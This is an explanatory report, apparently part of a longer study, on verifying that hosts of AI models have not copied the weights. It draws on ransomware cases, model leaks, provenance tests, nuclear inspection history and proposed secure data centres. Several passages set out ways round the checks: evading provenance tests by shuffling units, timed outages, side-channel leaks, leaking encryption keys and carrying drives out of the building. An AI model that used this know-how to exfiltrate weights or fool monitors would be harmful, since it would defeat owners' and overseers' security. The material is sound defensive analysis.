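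LockBit was a criminal group whose software encrypted the files of companies and public bodies. The group and its partners also stole copies and threatened to publish them. The group promised victims who paid that it would delete its copies. This might have seemed credible, because a reputation for keeping promises would encourage later victims to pay. In February 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency and its partners took over the group's systems and found data there from victims who had paid. American prosecutors later accused the group's alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, of keeping copies despite the promises.

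Concern for its reputation gave LockBit little reason to delete stolen data, because victims could not check whether it had. The police learned what LockBit had kept by taking control of the servers that held the copies, which an AI company could not expect to do with a foreign government's servers.

PowerSchool, an American company, makes software that schools use to keep student records. In December 2024, an intruder used stolen login details to copy records from many of its customers. Prosecutors later said the theft affected more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. PowerSchool paid a ransom and told customers in January 2025 that it had received a video of the data being deleted. In May, several school systems, including Toronto's, received new extortion demands. PowerSchool said that samples of the data matched those stolen in December, and acknowledged there had always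 been a risk that the thieves would not delete the data, despite the "assurances and evidence" they had provided.

The video may well have been genuine, since the thieves could have filmed the deletion of one copy and kept another. The schools found out about the surviving copy only because an extortionist tried to make money from it and had to show them a sample to do so.

| Case | Assurance | How the surviving data came to light |
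|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Signed certifications | Former insiders and journalists |
| LockBit | The group's promise | Police took over its systems |
| PowerSchool | Assurances and a video | New demands for money, with samples |

These cases don't show how often promises to delete data are false. A victim can't tell whether someone deleted the data or quietly kept it, and neither outcome makes the news. The LockBit evidence is the least affected by this problem, because the criminals did not choose what the police would find. But the National Crime Agency said only that some of the data came from victims who had paid, which is not enough to calculate a rate.

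### The leaked Mistral model

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, a model that Mistral sold access to without publishing the weights. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed a leak, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built that model by further training Meta's Llama 2.

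The copy came from an employee of a Mistral customer that had received the weights legitimately. A break-in alarm at Mistral would not have helped, and the customer might not have noticed anything unusual, since its employees were allowed to use the file. The leak became known because the copy was published. If the employee had kept it on a private drive, Mistral would probably have had no reason to ask about it.

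A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a copy. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's worked, but in general an owner can give each host a slightly different version of the weights and so trace a copy that surfaces to the host it came from. That could deter a host from publishing the weights or selling them to someone indiscreet. It does much less to deter a host that plans to run the copy in private, since the owner needs a copy to read the mark. A host with two customers' versions could also compare them to look for the differences.

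Meta's original LLaMA model leaked in a similar way in 2023. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and about a week after it announced the model, someone posted them publicly on an online forum. Both leaks could be established without a forensic investigation.

### Testing where a model came from

A leak is obvious when the published file is recognisably the same as the stolen one. A thief might instead train the stolen model a little further, compress it or rearrange it, and present the result as an original model. Statistical tests can often expose this, and work considerably better than an inspector's search for traces of copying.

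In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed tests that compare the weights of two models to assess whether they started training from separate sets of random numbers. Every model starts from random numbers, and later training usually leaves many similarities to that starting point. A model built from a stolen copy shares its starting point with the original, unlike one built independently.

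One of the tests depends on the fact that a layer's internal units can be put in a different order, with their connections, without changing what the model does. In ordinary training, no order is more probable than any other. The test then works like this:

1. Measure how similar the suspect model is to the original, unit by unit.
2. Make many versions of the original with the units shuffled into random orders.
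3. Measure how similar the suspect is to each shuffled version.
4. Count how many shuffled versions are at least as similar to the suspect as the real original is.

If the models are unrelated, the real original is just one more random ordering and has no special place in the ranking. The error rate follows from this:

p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as similar) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled versions)

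With 999 shuffled versions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. An owner who accuses only at that level has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accusing an unrelated model in each test, whatever data the two models were trained on. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair.

A thief who knows about the test can try to evade it by shuffling the units of the stolen copy. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore designed another test that first works out which units correspond. In many language models, two sets of weights feed each unit. The new test matches the two models' units using one set, matches them again using the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. For unrelated models, they agree only by chance. This test resists deliberate disguise and works between models of different sizes. It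 identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its false-alarm rate is no longer mathematically guaranteed, although it behaved as expected in their experiments.

Both tests need the suspect's weights, which a thief has no reason to hand over. An owner who can only send questions to the suspect model has to accept weaker evidence. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave the suspect and the original the same openings of text and counted how often they chose the same next word or word fragment. They concluded that the suspect was derived from the original if it agreed with the original significantly more often than with models known to be unrelated.

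They tried this on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. Of the models that the test identified as derived, 90% to 95% were, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. An owner who screened thousands of models, nearly all of them unrelated, could expect a larger share of the accusations to be wrong, because that share depends on how common derived models are. The tested models were also far smaller than today's frontier models, so the figures may not carry over.

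Another complication is *distillation*, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model may behave like the existing one even though nobody copied any weights. If its training started from its own random weights, the weight comparisons would classify it as independent, which is correct as far as theft of the file is concerned. Distillation is harder to tell from theft when only the models' answers are available.

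None of these tests can begin until the owner has found a suspect. For a single stolen copy, the chance of exposure is roughly:

chance of exposure = chance that the owner gets access to the suspect model × chance that the test recognises it

If a test recognises 85% of derived models but there is only a 2% chance that the thief ever lets outsiders query the copy, the chance of exposure is 1.7%. A perfect test would raise it to 2%. If an intelligence service runs a stolen model on its own computers for its own analysts, the owner can't compare the weights or test the model's answers. A positive result would show that a copy exists, but not which host leaked it, unless the weights carry a watermark.

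### How few known thefts to expect

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their companies' model weights, and for details of the companies' defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

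Alper noted that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models. Part of the difference may be real, since distillation is easier than breaking into a secure system, but distillation is also much easier to notice. To distill a model that runs on its owner's servers, somebody has to send it many questions, and the owner can log every one. Somebody who has stolen the weights can ask as many questions as they like without the owner seeing them.

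Known thefts are therefore a biased sample. A copy usually becomes known because somebody publishes it, tries to sell it, uses it for extortion or talks about it, or because the police find it while investigating something else. A leak by someone who wants attention will nearly always become known. A state that wants an advantage over its rivals has good reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would prompt the owner to tighten security and might bring sanctions, so the thefts that worry Khanna most are among the least likely to become known.

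A simple calculation shows how little a low count may mean. Suppose that N thefts for secret use have taken place, and that each has an independent chance r of having come to light by now. The probability that none of them has is:

(1 − r)ᴺ

If r is 2%, there would be an even chance after 34 secret thefts that nobody had heard of any of them. The table shows how many thefts there could have been before hearing of none became surprising, meaning that its probability fell below 5%.

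| Chance that a secret theft comes to light | Most secret thefts for which silence would not be surprising |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 2% | 148 |
| 1% | 298 |

The larger numbers are unrealistic as estimates of theft, because few companies have models worth this much effort and breaking into those companies is difficult. An upper limit derived from the known cases depends almost entirely on r, which nobody has measured for model weights. To measure it, researchers would need a list of all thefts, including the secret ones, and would have to count how many became public. RAND's experts thought that the share was very small for top-tier state attacks in general, which would put weights near the bottom of the table.

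Khanna's letters could help the public learn more of what the companies know. A company may have detected an intrusion without disclosing it, or stopped an attacker before they reached the weights. Information about failed attempts would be particularly useful because it would show who is trying to steal weights and how. But he asked about *known* attempts, so a company could answer truthfully and still omit a theft it had missed. The lack of reported thefts also doesn't show that secret thefts are common, since there would be no reports if no theft had ever happened.

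## What arms inspectors could and could not conclude

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades trying to show that something is absent, sometimes in countries that worked hard to mislead them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does most of this work, checking that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its accounting methods suit uranium and plutonium, which nobody can duplicate. Similar accounting failed in Iraq, where the government had destroyed weapons without witnesses. It also gave inspectors no way to account for copies of a bomb design.

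### Accounting for material

A state under full safeguards declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the books with what they find. For each plant or store, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 40. It should then hold 520. If inspectors measure only 512, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium one *significant quantity*, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb.

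Every measurement of nuclear material has some error. A plant that processes 4,000 kilograms a year and measures to within 0.2% could show a discrepancy of 8 kilograms without any theft. Inspectors therefore need targets for how much missing material they should be able to detect, how soon and with what certainty. An advisory group proposed such figures in 1977, including a detection probability and a false-alarm probability. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements.

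The calculation works because a state that wants another 8 kilograms of plutonium needs a reactor to make it and a plant to separate it. Copying model weights requires nothing comparable, so a host's accounts would balance however many copies it had made.

Inspectors also have more time when they monitor nuclear material. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In a July letter, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of this goal and said that verification of Iran's declared stock was overdue. Even good records lose their value if inspectors can't check them. A monthly check would be far too slow for weights, which take minutes to copy.

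### Why sampling works for plutonium

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they choose some at random. Suppose that N containers are on the declared list, that somebody has emptied k of them, and that the inspectors check n. If a check always recognises an empty container, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n containers from N. C(N − k, n) is the number of those choices that miss every empty one. For 1,000 containers and 100 checks, the results are:

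| Containers emptied (k) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.6% |

If each container holds 160 grams of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kilograms has to empty 50 of them. The inspectors could check only 57 containers and still have a 95% chance of noticing. The significant quantity matters so much to the method because a thief who has to take that much leaves many traces.

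Someone who wants a model needs only one copy. If the host hides that copy on one of 1,000 declared drives, inspectors who check 100 drives have a 10% chance of finding it, and they would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance. These figures assume the host has not encrypted the copy.

The formula also covers only items on the list. If q is the probability that the host keeps its copy somewhere else, the chance of finding it falls to:

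(1 − q) × n ÷ N

If there is an 80% chance that the copy is not on a declared drive, checking every declared drive would find it only 20% of the time. If the copy is certainly elsewhere, the chance of finding it is zero. A sensible host would store it elsewhere, possibly in another country.

### How the IAEA words a negative

The IAEA matches its conclusions to what its inspectors were allowed to see. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists conclusions of different scope. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, and the agency concluded that those items had remained in peaceful use. It concluded the same about all *declared* nuclear material in 61 other states. It reached the "broader conclusion", that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, for only 75 states.

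To reach the broader conclusion, the IAEA must find "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities", the standard wording it quoted in a March report on Iran (IAEA, 2025). This describes the result of a search and does not mean that nothing is hidden. States can wait years for the broader conclusion. The European Union noted in a 2026 statement to the agency's board that 63 states had accepted the necessary agreements and were still under evaluation.

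The IAEA draws a finer distinction in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), its report on Libya's former weapons programme. It calls a state's account "consistent" when the account holds together and agrees with everything the agency knows. It calls the account "not inconsistent" when no credible information contradicts it but there is too little information to confirm it, for example because the events took place long ago. The agency says it has less confidence in the second case.

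A host's statement that it never copied the weights would usually warrant the weaker description. The IAEA says openly when its confidence is lower, and this practice would be worth adopting for AI because readers can mistake a bare "no evidence of copying" for a finding of innocence.

### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. Its president ordered their destruction in February 1990. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), technicians had melted down all of the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the country's atomic energy corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before safeguards took effect. The government didn't reveal the weapons programme until March 1993, so inspectors had to reconstruct its history.

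The inspectors concentrated on the pilot enrichment plant that had made the weapons uranium. Enrichment separates uranium-235, the useful form, from the rest of the uranium without creating or destroying either. The uranium-235 that entered the plant therefore had to equal the uranium-235 in its products, waste and losses. Natural uranium contains about 7 grams of uranium-235 per kilogram. If a plant leaves 3 of those grams in the waste, it needs more than 200 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram that is 90% uranium-235. If someone hid that kilogram, the accounts would be short by 900 grams of uranium-235.

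The first calculation showed apparent discrepancies at the pilot plant and at a larger one that made low-enriched uranium. The inspectors reviewed many thousands of operating records, including those from shutdowns, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the process. After this review, the discrepancy at the pilot plant was within normal uncertainties. They also calculated how much weapons uranium the pilot plant could have made and found the declared amount consistent with that. The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved when the agency reported in September 1993.

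This was possible because South Africa cooperated, letting the team visit every site it asked for, including some that weren't on the government's list. In a 1995 account, IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos stressed how much the work depended on access to closed plants and operating archives. Even so, the agency didn't draw its broader conclusion about South Africa until 2010, according to Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*.

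The inspectors could conclude much less about the weapon designs. On 17 March 1993, the president ordered the programme's documentation destroyed. Officials finished on 23 March, a day before he announced the programme's existence and two days before inspectors first visited its main facilities. South African History Online reports that about 12,000 documents were destroyed and that their loss left significant gaps in the historical record.

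The IAEA's general conclusions cover the uranium, the facilities and the weapon components, but don't include a finding that no copy of the drawings survived. Kelley, who assessed the weapons for the agency, writes that South Africa's declarations about them proved true "as far as could be determined". He also writes that both sides had agreed to bar the inspectors from investigating foreign suppliers, including suppliers of documents and computer codes, so the inspectors couldn't follow up one obvious way that related files might have existed abroad.

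South Africa's case supports a finding of completeness for uranium because inspectors could test the uranium's operating history. For the information, they relied mostly on what the government told them. They made that information harder to verify by recommending that South Africa destroy the remaining sensitive drawings and photographs, and the archive records after three months. This made sense for preventing the spread of weapons, but it conflicts with Kelley's first lesson from his career, which is not to destroy evidence before somebody has analysed it thoroughly.

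### Iraq

Iraq's case shows what a country can lose by destroying proof that it complied. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared some of these weapons and hid others. It later said it had secretly destroyed the hidden ones in the summer of 1991 because they would otherwise "complicate matters".

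UN inspectors could not establish how much Iraq had destroyed. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document by the UN inspection commission UNMOVIC, describes this as one of the major problems the commission's predecessor faced, especially with chemical and biological agents and missile fuel. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the relevant documents.

Suppose a country made 100 tonnes of a chemical weapon, used 60 in a war and destroyed 25 in front of inspectors. It says it destroyed the other 15 in private. The inspectors can confirm what happened to 85 tonnes, but they can't tell from these figures whether the last 15 are gone or in a bunker.

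Iraq's earlier lies made its explanation harder to believe. It had disguised its main biological weapons plant by converting it to civilian use, and it didn't admit to the programme until July 1995, after inspectors had gathered overwhelming evidence. Even then, it denied having made any biological weapons. The next month, the general who had run the weapons programmes defected. Iraq then handed over boxes of records from his chicken farm and changed its story again.

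By March 2003, UNMOVIC had a database of about a million entries and a list of about 100 unresolved issues. Its inspectors had made 731 visits to 411 sites since the previous November, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, but the visits had not shortened the list. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Hans Blix, who led the commission, had told the Security Council that he needed credible accounts of the missing items, or the items themselves "if they exist".

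Blix (2003) reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that, as of June, inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes. He said this did not prove that the missing items didn't exist, but that nobody was justified in concluding that they did exist just because they were unaccounted for. The inspectors might have found so little because Iraq had either destroyed the weapons or hidden them well.

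By then the United States and its allies had invaded. Their search teams found some munitions from before 1991 but no stockpiles, so Iraq's claim to have destroyed its hidden weapons seems to have been largely true. Iraq had spent 12 years under sanctions and had paid for the inspections out of its oil revenue. Better records might have ended the sanctions sooner, but it is less clear that they would have prevented the war. Kelley writes that documents seized from Iraqi trading companies in early 2003 discredited claims of a revived nuclear programme, but the invasion went ahead.

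The nuclear inspectors in Iraq reached a much firmer conclusion of absence than their colleagues did. In Kelley's judgement, the IAEA had thoroughly documented the absence of a nuclear programme by 2003. He was once a deputy leader of the agency's Iraq team, so he is not neutral, but the team did have an easier task. Making plutonium takes a reactor, for example, and regular samples from Iraq's waterways gave useful evidence that no secret one was running. The team could also draw on seized documents, suppliers' records and aerial photographs. But the IAEA contaminated several samples while handling them and wrongly accused Iraq as a result.

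A company that hosts AI models could innocently end up in Iraq's position. Suppose its technicians routinely shred failed drives, and two years later a model's owner asks what happened to 15 of them. The company may have followed good security practice, but it can't prove that it didn't keep the drives and falsify the paperwork. It would have been better off storing the drives until the owner could send someone to watch their destruction. That witness could confirm what happened to the drives, but not that nobody had copied them first.

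### The Khan network's bomb designs

The closest nuclear precedent for stolen weights is a set of computer files. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a black-market network that sold nuclear technology to several countries. Libya, one of its customers, gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and gave the IAEA a set of documents on how to design and make a bomb.

The agency spent almost five years checking Libya's account. It could often verify much of what Libya said about physical goods. It measured the contents of drums said to hold 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate, and the results matched Libya's declaration. It also traced the route by which about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, had reached the country. Libya also produced two boxes of microfiches with plans for other nuclear plants, and the numbering on the boxes suggested that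 several more could be missing. Libya said it had received no others.

Inspectors could conclude less about computer files. The IAEA put Libya's weapon documents under seal outside the country, but it learned from interviews and computers that members of the network had substantial information on making nuclear weapons. Some of it was more up to date than a related document found in Iran. The IAEA reported that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread, and called this "a matter of serious concern". It did not estimate how many copies existed or give any assurance that it had found them all.

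Officials spoke more frankly when they were anonymous. Dawn reported that, according to a senior diplomat, the agency had known since 2005 that the network was peddling a sophisticated weapon design electronically. An IAEA official told The Independent that "the genie is out of the bottle", but added that the design was incomplete. Officials had confirmed that computers belonging to Swiss businessmen contained plans for at least two types of nuclear weapon, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*.

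#### The Tinner files

Those businessmen were Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, engineers whom the Swiss authorities suspected of supplying the network. Investigators had seized their files as evidence. On 14 November 2007, the Swiss government decided to destroy all of the material. *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliament's oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, states that the government wanted to keep the files, above all the weapon plans, from falling into the wrong hands.

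The conditions for a reliable deletion were close to ideal. Switzerland had the files in its own custody, wanted them destroyed, and carried out the destruction in front of the IAEA. President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction in May 2008. At the end of that year, federal prosecutors found copies in their own archives. According to the Swiss federal authorities' *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013), the copies included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, as well as documents on enriching uranium.

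Swissinfo's *Ministers refuse to release nuclear-bomb file* reported that the government had made copies before destroying the originals. Although the destruction of the originals was witnessed, another office of the same state still had copies.

The government kept the copies until the Tinners' convictions became final, then destroyed them in 2013, again under IAEA supervision. The agency asked to keep a few enrichment documents, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. The destruction covered only the known Swiss copies. Crail had already noted in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the network might have shared an advanced design with other members or with customers such as Iran and North Korea.

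A US Army office put parts of one of Iraq's declarations online without removing sensitive information on bomb design. The IAEA asked the United States to take the document down, but Kelley writes that it is unclear how many parties had viewed or copied it by then.

In Libya, the IAEA could partly get around the problem of copies by assessing whether the country was able to build a weapon. It examined workshops, research institutes and military sites, and concluded that Libya was not capable of designing or making the components of a weapon. A bomb design is of limited use without fissile material and factories, so inspectors can monitor those instead of searching for copies. Running stolen weights requires much less equipment, and a single server can be enough.

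### What carries over to model weights

Declarations are probably the most useful part of the method. If a host has to list every drive, chip and backup in advance, an inspector who finds an unlisted drive can establish a violation without reading the drive. That avoids the problem of encrypted copies, at least for drives that inspectors can find. Falsifying a detailed declaration is also risky. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was only a few paragraphs long, and inspectors found facilities and tonnes of material missing from it almost as soon as they began work.

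Access is just as important, and its timing matters more for weights than for uranium. South Africa could open its plants after the fact because the plants had produced years of records that had to agree with one another. Inspectors would need to be present while the host had the weights.

Inspectors also need sources that the host doesn't control. In Iraq, they used serial numbers to look for machines that foreign companies were known to have delivered. In 2007, members of the Khan network told the IAEA about dealings with Libya that the country had left out of its own timeline. For a data center, an inspector might ask chip makers for sales records, a network company for traffic logs, and former employees for accounts of what they had seen. A host would find it much harder to make all of these agree with a false story than to edit its own logs.

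Material accounting works for chips, which are physical objects that someone must manufacture and ship. Some proposals for verifying AI agreements depend on counting chips. But even a complete count would not show how many copies of a model exist, because copying weights does not use up chips and a copy can sit unused on an ordinary drive.

Running a stolen model also need not leave the large, visible signs that a nuclear programme does. A host would need no unusual building to run the model for a few analysts, though it would need a big data centre to serve millions of customers. Satellites could photograph that data centre but could not show which model it was running.

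When UNMOVIC couldn't establish what had happened, it hoped that stronger monitoring might compensate. That was reasonable for chemical weapons or missiles, because a state would need factories to rebuild its arsenal, and inspectors could watch them. A host that already has a copy of the weights doesn't have to build anything. Monitoring that starts after a gap in custody can protect the next model, but it can't compensate for the possibility that the host copied the previous model's weights during the gap.

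## How much assurance monitored custody could give

An owner who wants evidence about copying has to start collecting it before the weights arrive. In monitored custody, people and equipment outside the host's control watch the machines for as long as the weights are on them, so the record doesn't come from the party under suspicion. If the monitoring was continuous and would have caught most thefts, a record with no sign of copying is good evidence that nobody copied the weights. The most detailed public designs for this kind of monitoring are still drafts and proposals.

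### Covering the whole period

To keep custody unbroken, the owner or an inspector would have to:

1. Examine the hardware before it enters the building, in case someone has planted a device in it.
2. List every machine, drive and cable, and attach monitors to the links that lead out.
3. Deliver the weights encrypted, and release the key only once the monitors are working.
4. Watch the doors, the links and every repair while the weights are on site.
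5. Stay until somebody has wiped or destroyed each part that held the weights, in front of a witness.

Even monitoring that works 99.99% of the time is off for about 53 minutes a year, long enough to copy Mistral's Large 4 three times over a 10 gigabit-per-second link. An outside thief would seldom be ready for a random outage, but a host controls the building's power and could cause an outage at a time of its choosing. The machines would therefore have to stop and clear their memory whenever the monitoring stopped, so a faulty camera could interrupt the service to customers.

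### Buildings designed to keep weights in

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that run trained models and protect them from the most advanced state attackers. Each site's computers would be divided into strictly separated parts, connected by *data diodes*, which are links that carry data in only one direction. One way to make a diode is to put only a laser at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other. Critical components would have as few features as possible, which makes it easier to use *formal methods* to prove mathematically that they do what their specifications say.

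RAND says such a center can be built today with proven technologies, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The security requires limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Restricted access protects the owner only if the owner, or someone it trusts, decides who gets in, because a host that controls the doors can admit its own engineers.

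The industry task force working towards SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, published more detailed requirements in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to withstand an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It would cut the company's most sensitive network off from the outside world. Within that network, every machine with direct access to the weights would have to be in a *weight enclave* inside a single facility. Only software that the company has tested and signed could run in the enclave, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave it. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

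The physical rules come largely from American standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They forbid windows and wireless devices and require shielding to keep radio signals in. People enter through two interlocking doors. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and one of them must escort anyone without it, including suppliers' technicians. Staff would inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

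Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and resist physical attack wherever readable data exist. Current products don't meet this standard. Their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they protect against, and NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a protected processor elsewhere in the server. New security features take years to develop, which is one reason the task force published its requirements early. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

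The document is version 0.1 and lists many open questions. It sets no figure for the limit on outgoing data. The task force doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still an initial public draft in July.

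For a hosted model, the most important open question is who certifies the building. Under the draft, a company's chief security officer or a site security manager certifies it, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. If the building belongs to a host, a certificate from the host's own security officer is just another declaration. The standard could support a claim about a host's building if the model owner's security officer signed the certificate and the model owner's staff actually controlled entry.

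### Monitoring a building that the host owns

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, starts from the harder case, in which the party under inspection owns and operates the machines. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The system is meant for an agreement between rival states about how they may use their AI chips. It would work like this:

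1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers. They turn it into *hashes*, short fingerprints that don't reveal the data, and send only these to the inspector.
2. The host stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it exactly.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to a small, isolated set of computers in the same building.
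4. These computers, which include some that each side trusts, rerun the calculation and compare their results. Only a brief verdict leaves the building.

The hashes remove one of the host's main advantages, the ability to edit stored traffic undetected, because an edited version won't match the hash that the inspector already holds. The inspector can also re-examine old records years later with better software, and the host can't know in advance what that software will find.

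The taps monitor only what passes through them, so people or instruments must also watch the building. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the outside perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters, and which devices they touch. Seals would be only an extra layer, because Cankaya thinks full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, "if ever". Chips are also hard to trust. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

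In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne suggests that a site combine signed statements from its components with tamper-evident cameras and logged access controls, then let outsiders check the resulting proofs. These proofs would show more than the components' statements alone, which a host may be able to forge.

Cankaya's system exists as a working draft. Stock exchanges and security teams already use commercial network taps, but a setup where rival parties check each other's taps still needs engineering work and hostile testing. Nobody has yet built the proposed fixed-function device for removing hidden signals from network traffic. There has been a first experiment with wiping memory under an inspector's control, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an inspector can tell from response times over a network which of two servers holds a piece of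 data.

The system is also meant to detect forbidden work, not to prove that nobody copied the weights. A state has to keep running forbidden work to benefit from it, which gives an inspector many chances to notice. If 0.1% of all tasks break the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a thief needs to copy the weights only once, and if that copy is one of a million recorded transfers, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance of catching it. An inspector looking for a copy would have to account for all outgoing data instead of sampling it.

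### Limits on outgoing data

If the owner can limit how fast data leave the site, the size of the weights becomes a real obstacle. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) looks at routes that bypass the monitored cables, such as radio signals, vibrations, power lines and even cooling water. Blocking these completely would be very expensive. MIRI suggests tolerating a few kilobits per second instead. At 5 kilobits per second, the 1.05 terabytes of Large 4 would take:

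8 × 1.05 trillion ÷ 5,000 = 1.68 billion seconds, or about 53 years

After two years, the host would have less than 4% of the file. Laboratory experiments that MIRI lists show how much faster some of these routes can be without defences:

| Route | Speed | Time to send Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrations through 6 cm of steel | 17 megabits per second | Under 6 days |
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips, at close range | 300 kilobits per second | 324 days |
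| The same, through a 15 cm concrete wall | 100 kilobits per second | 2.7 years |
| MIRI's example of a tolerable leak | 5 kilobits per second | 53 years |

The defences rely on a result from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

C is the highest rate at which a channel can carry data, B is the range of frequencies it uses, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. A metal enclosure weakens the signal, and a jammer adds noise that the host can't predict. To limit a 1-gigahertz-wide channel to 1 kilobit per second, the inspector has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The formula holds however clever the attacker is, but the inspector still has to check that the enclosure has no gaps and that the jammer works.

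MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for every eight racks of servers, well under 1% of the servers' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects states to want to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design.

Even a limit that works as planned has several weaknesses. The host could compress the weights first. At 5 kilobits per second, the 4-bit version of Large 4 would take about 31 years to leak, and the 233-gigabyte version about 12. Leaks from separate enclosures also add up. Suppose a site has 500 groups of chips, each with a full copy of the weights and its own enclosure, and each enclosure leaks 5 kilobits per second into space that the host controls. The host could collect the whole model in 39 days by taking a different part of the file from each group. The owner therefore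 has to limit the total leak from the site as well as the leak from each enclosure.

A slow leak is also enough to steal an encryption key. At 5 kilobits per second, a 256-bit key leaks in about a twentieth of a second. If the host kept a copy of the encrypted file when it arrived, it could use the leaked key to decrypt the weights. Limiting outgoing data therefore helps only if the owner also controls how the weights come in, or keeps the key in hardware that never releases it.

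A site with many customers may also need several gigabits per second to send them the model's answers, and at 5 gigabits per second the weights could leave in 28 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave. They suggest reducing the outputs, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary. Researchers are also working on ways to check that a model's outputs contain no hidden data.

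Finally, the limit doesn't stop anyone who can remove or tap the hardware. Carrying a copy of Large 4 out to a car in ten minutes moves it at 14 gigabits per second, nearly three million times the limit. A person could also attach a recorder to a cable inside the enclosure and collect it during a later repair. MIRI lists a smuggled flash drive and a planted bug among the things that would breach its defences. The figure of 53 years therefore holds only if guards, searches and cameras block the physical routes.

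### What proposals for AI agreements would check

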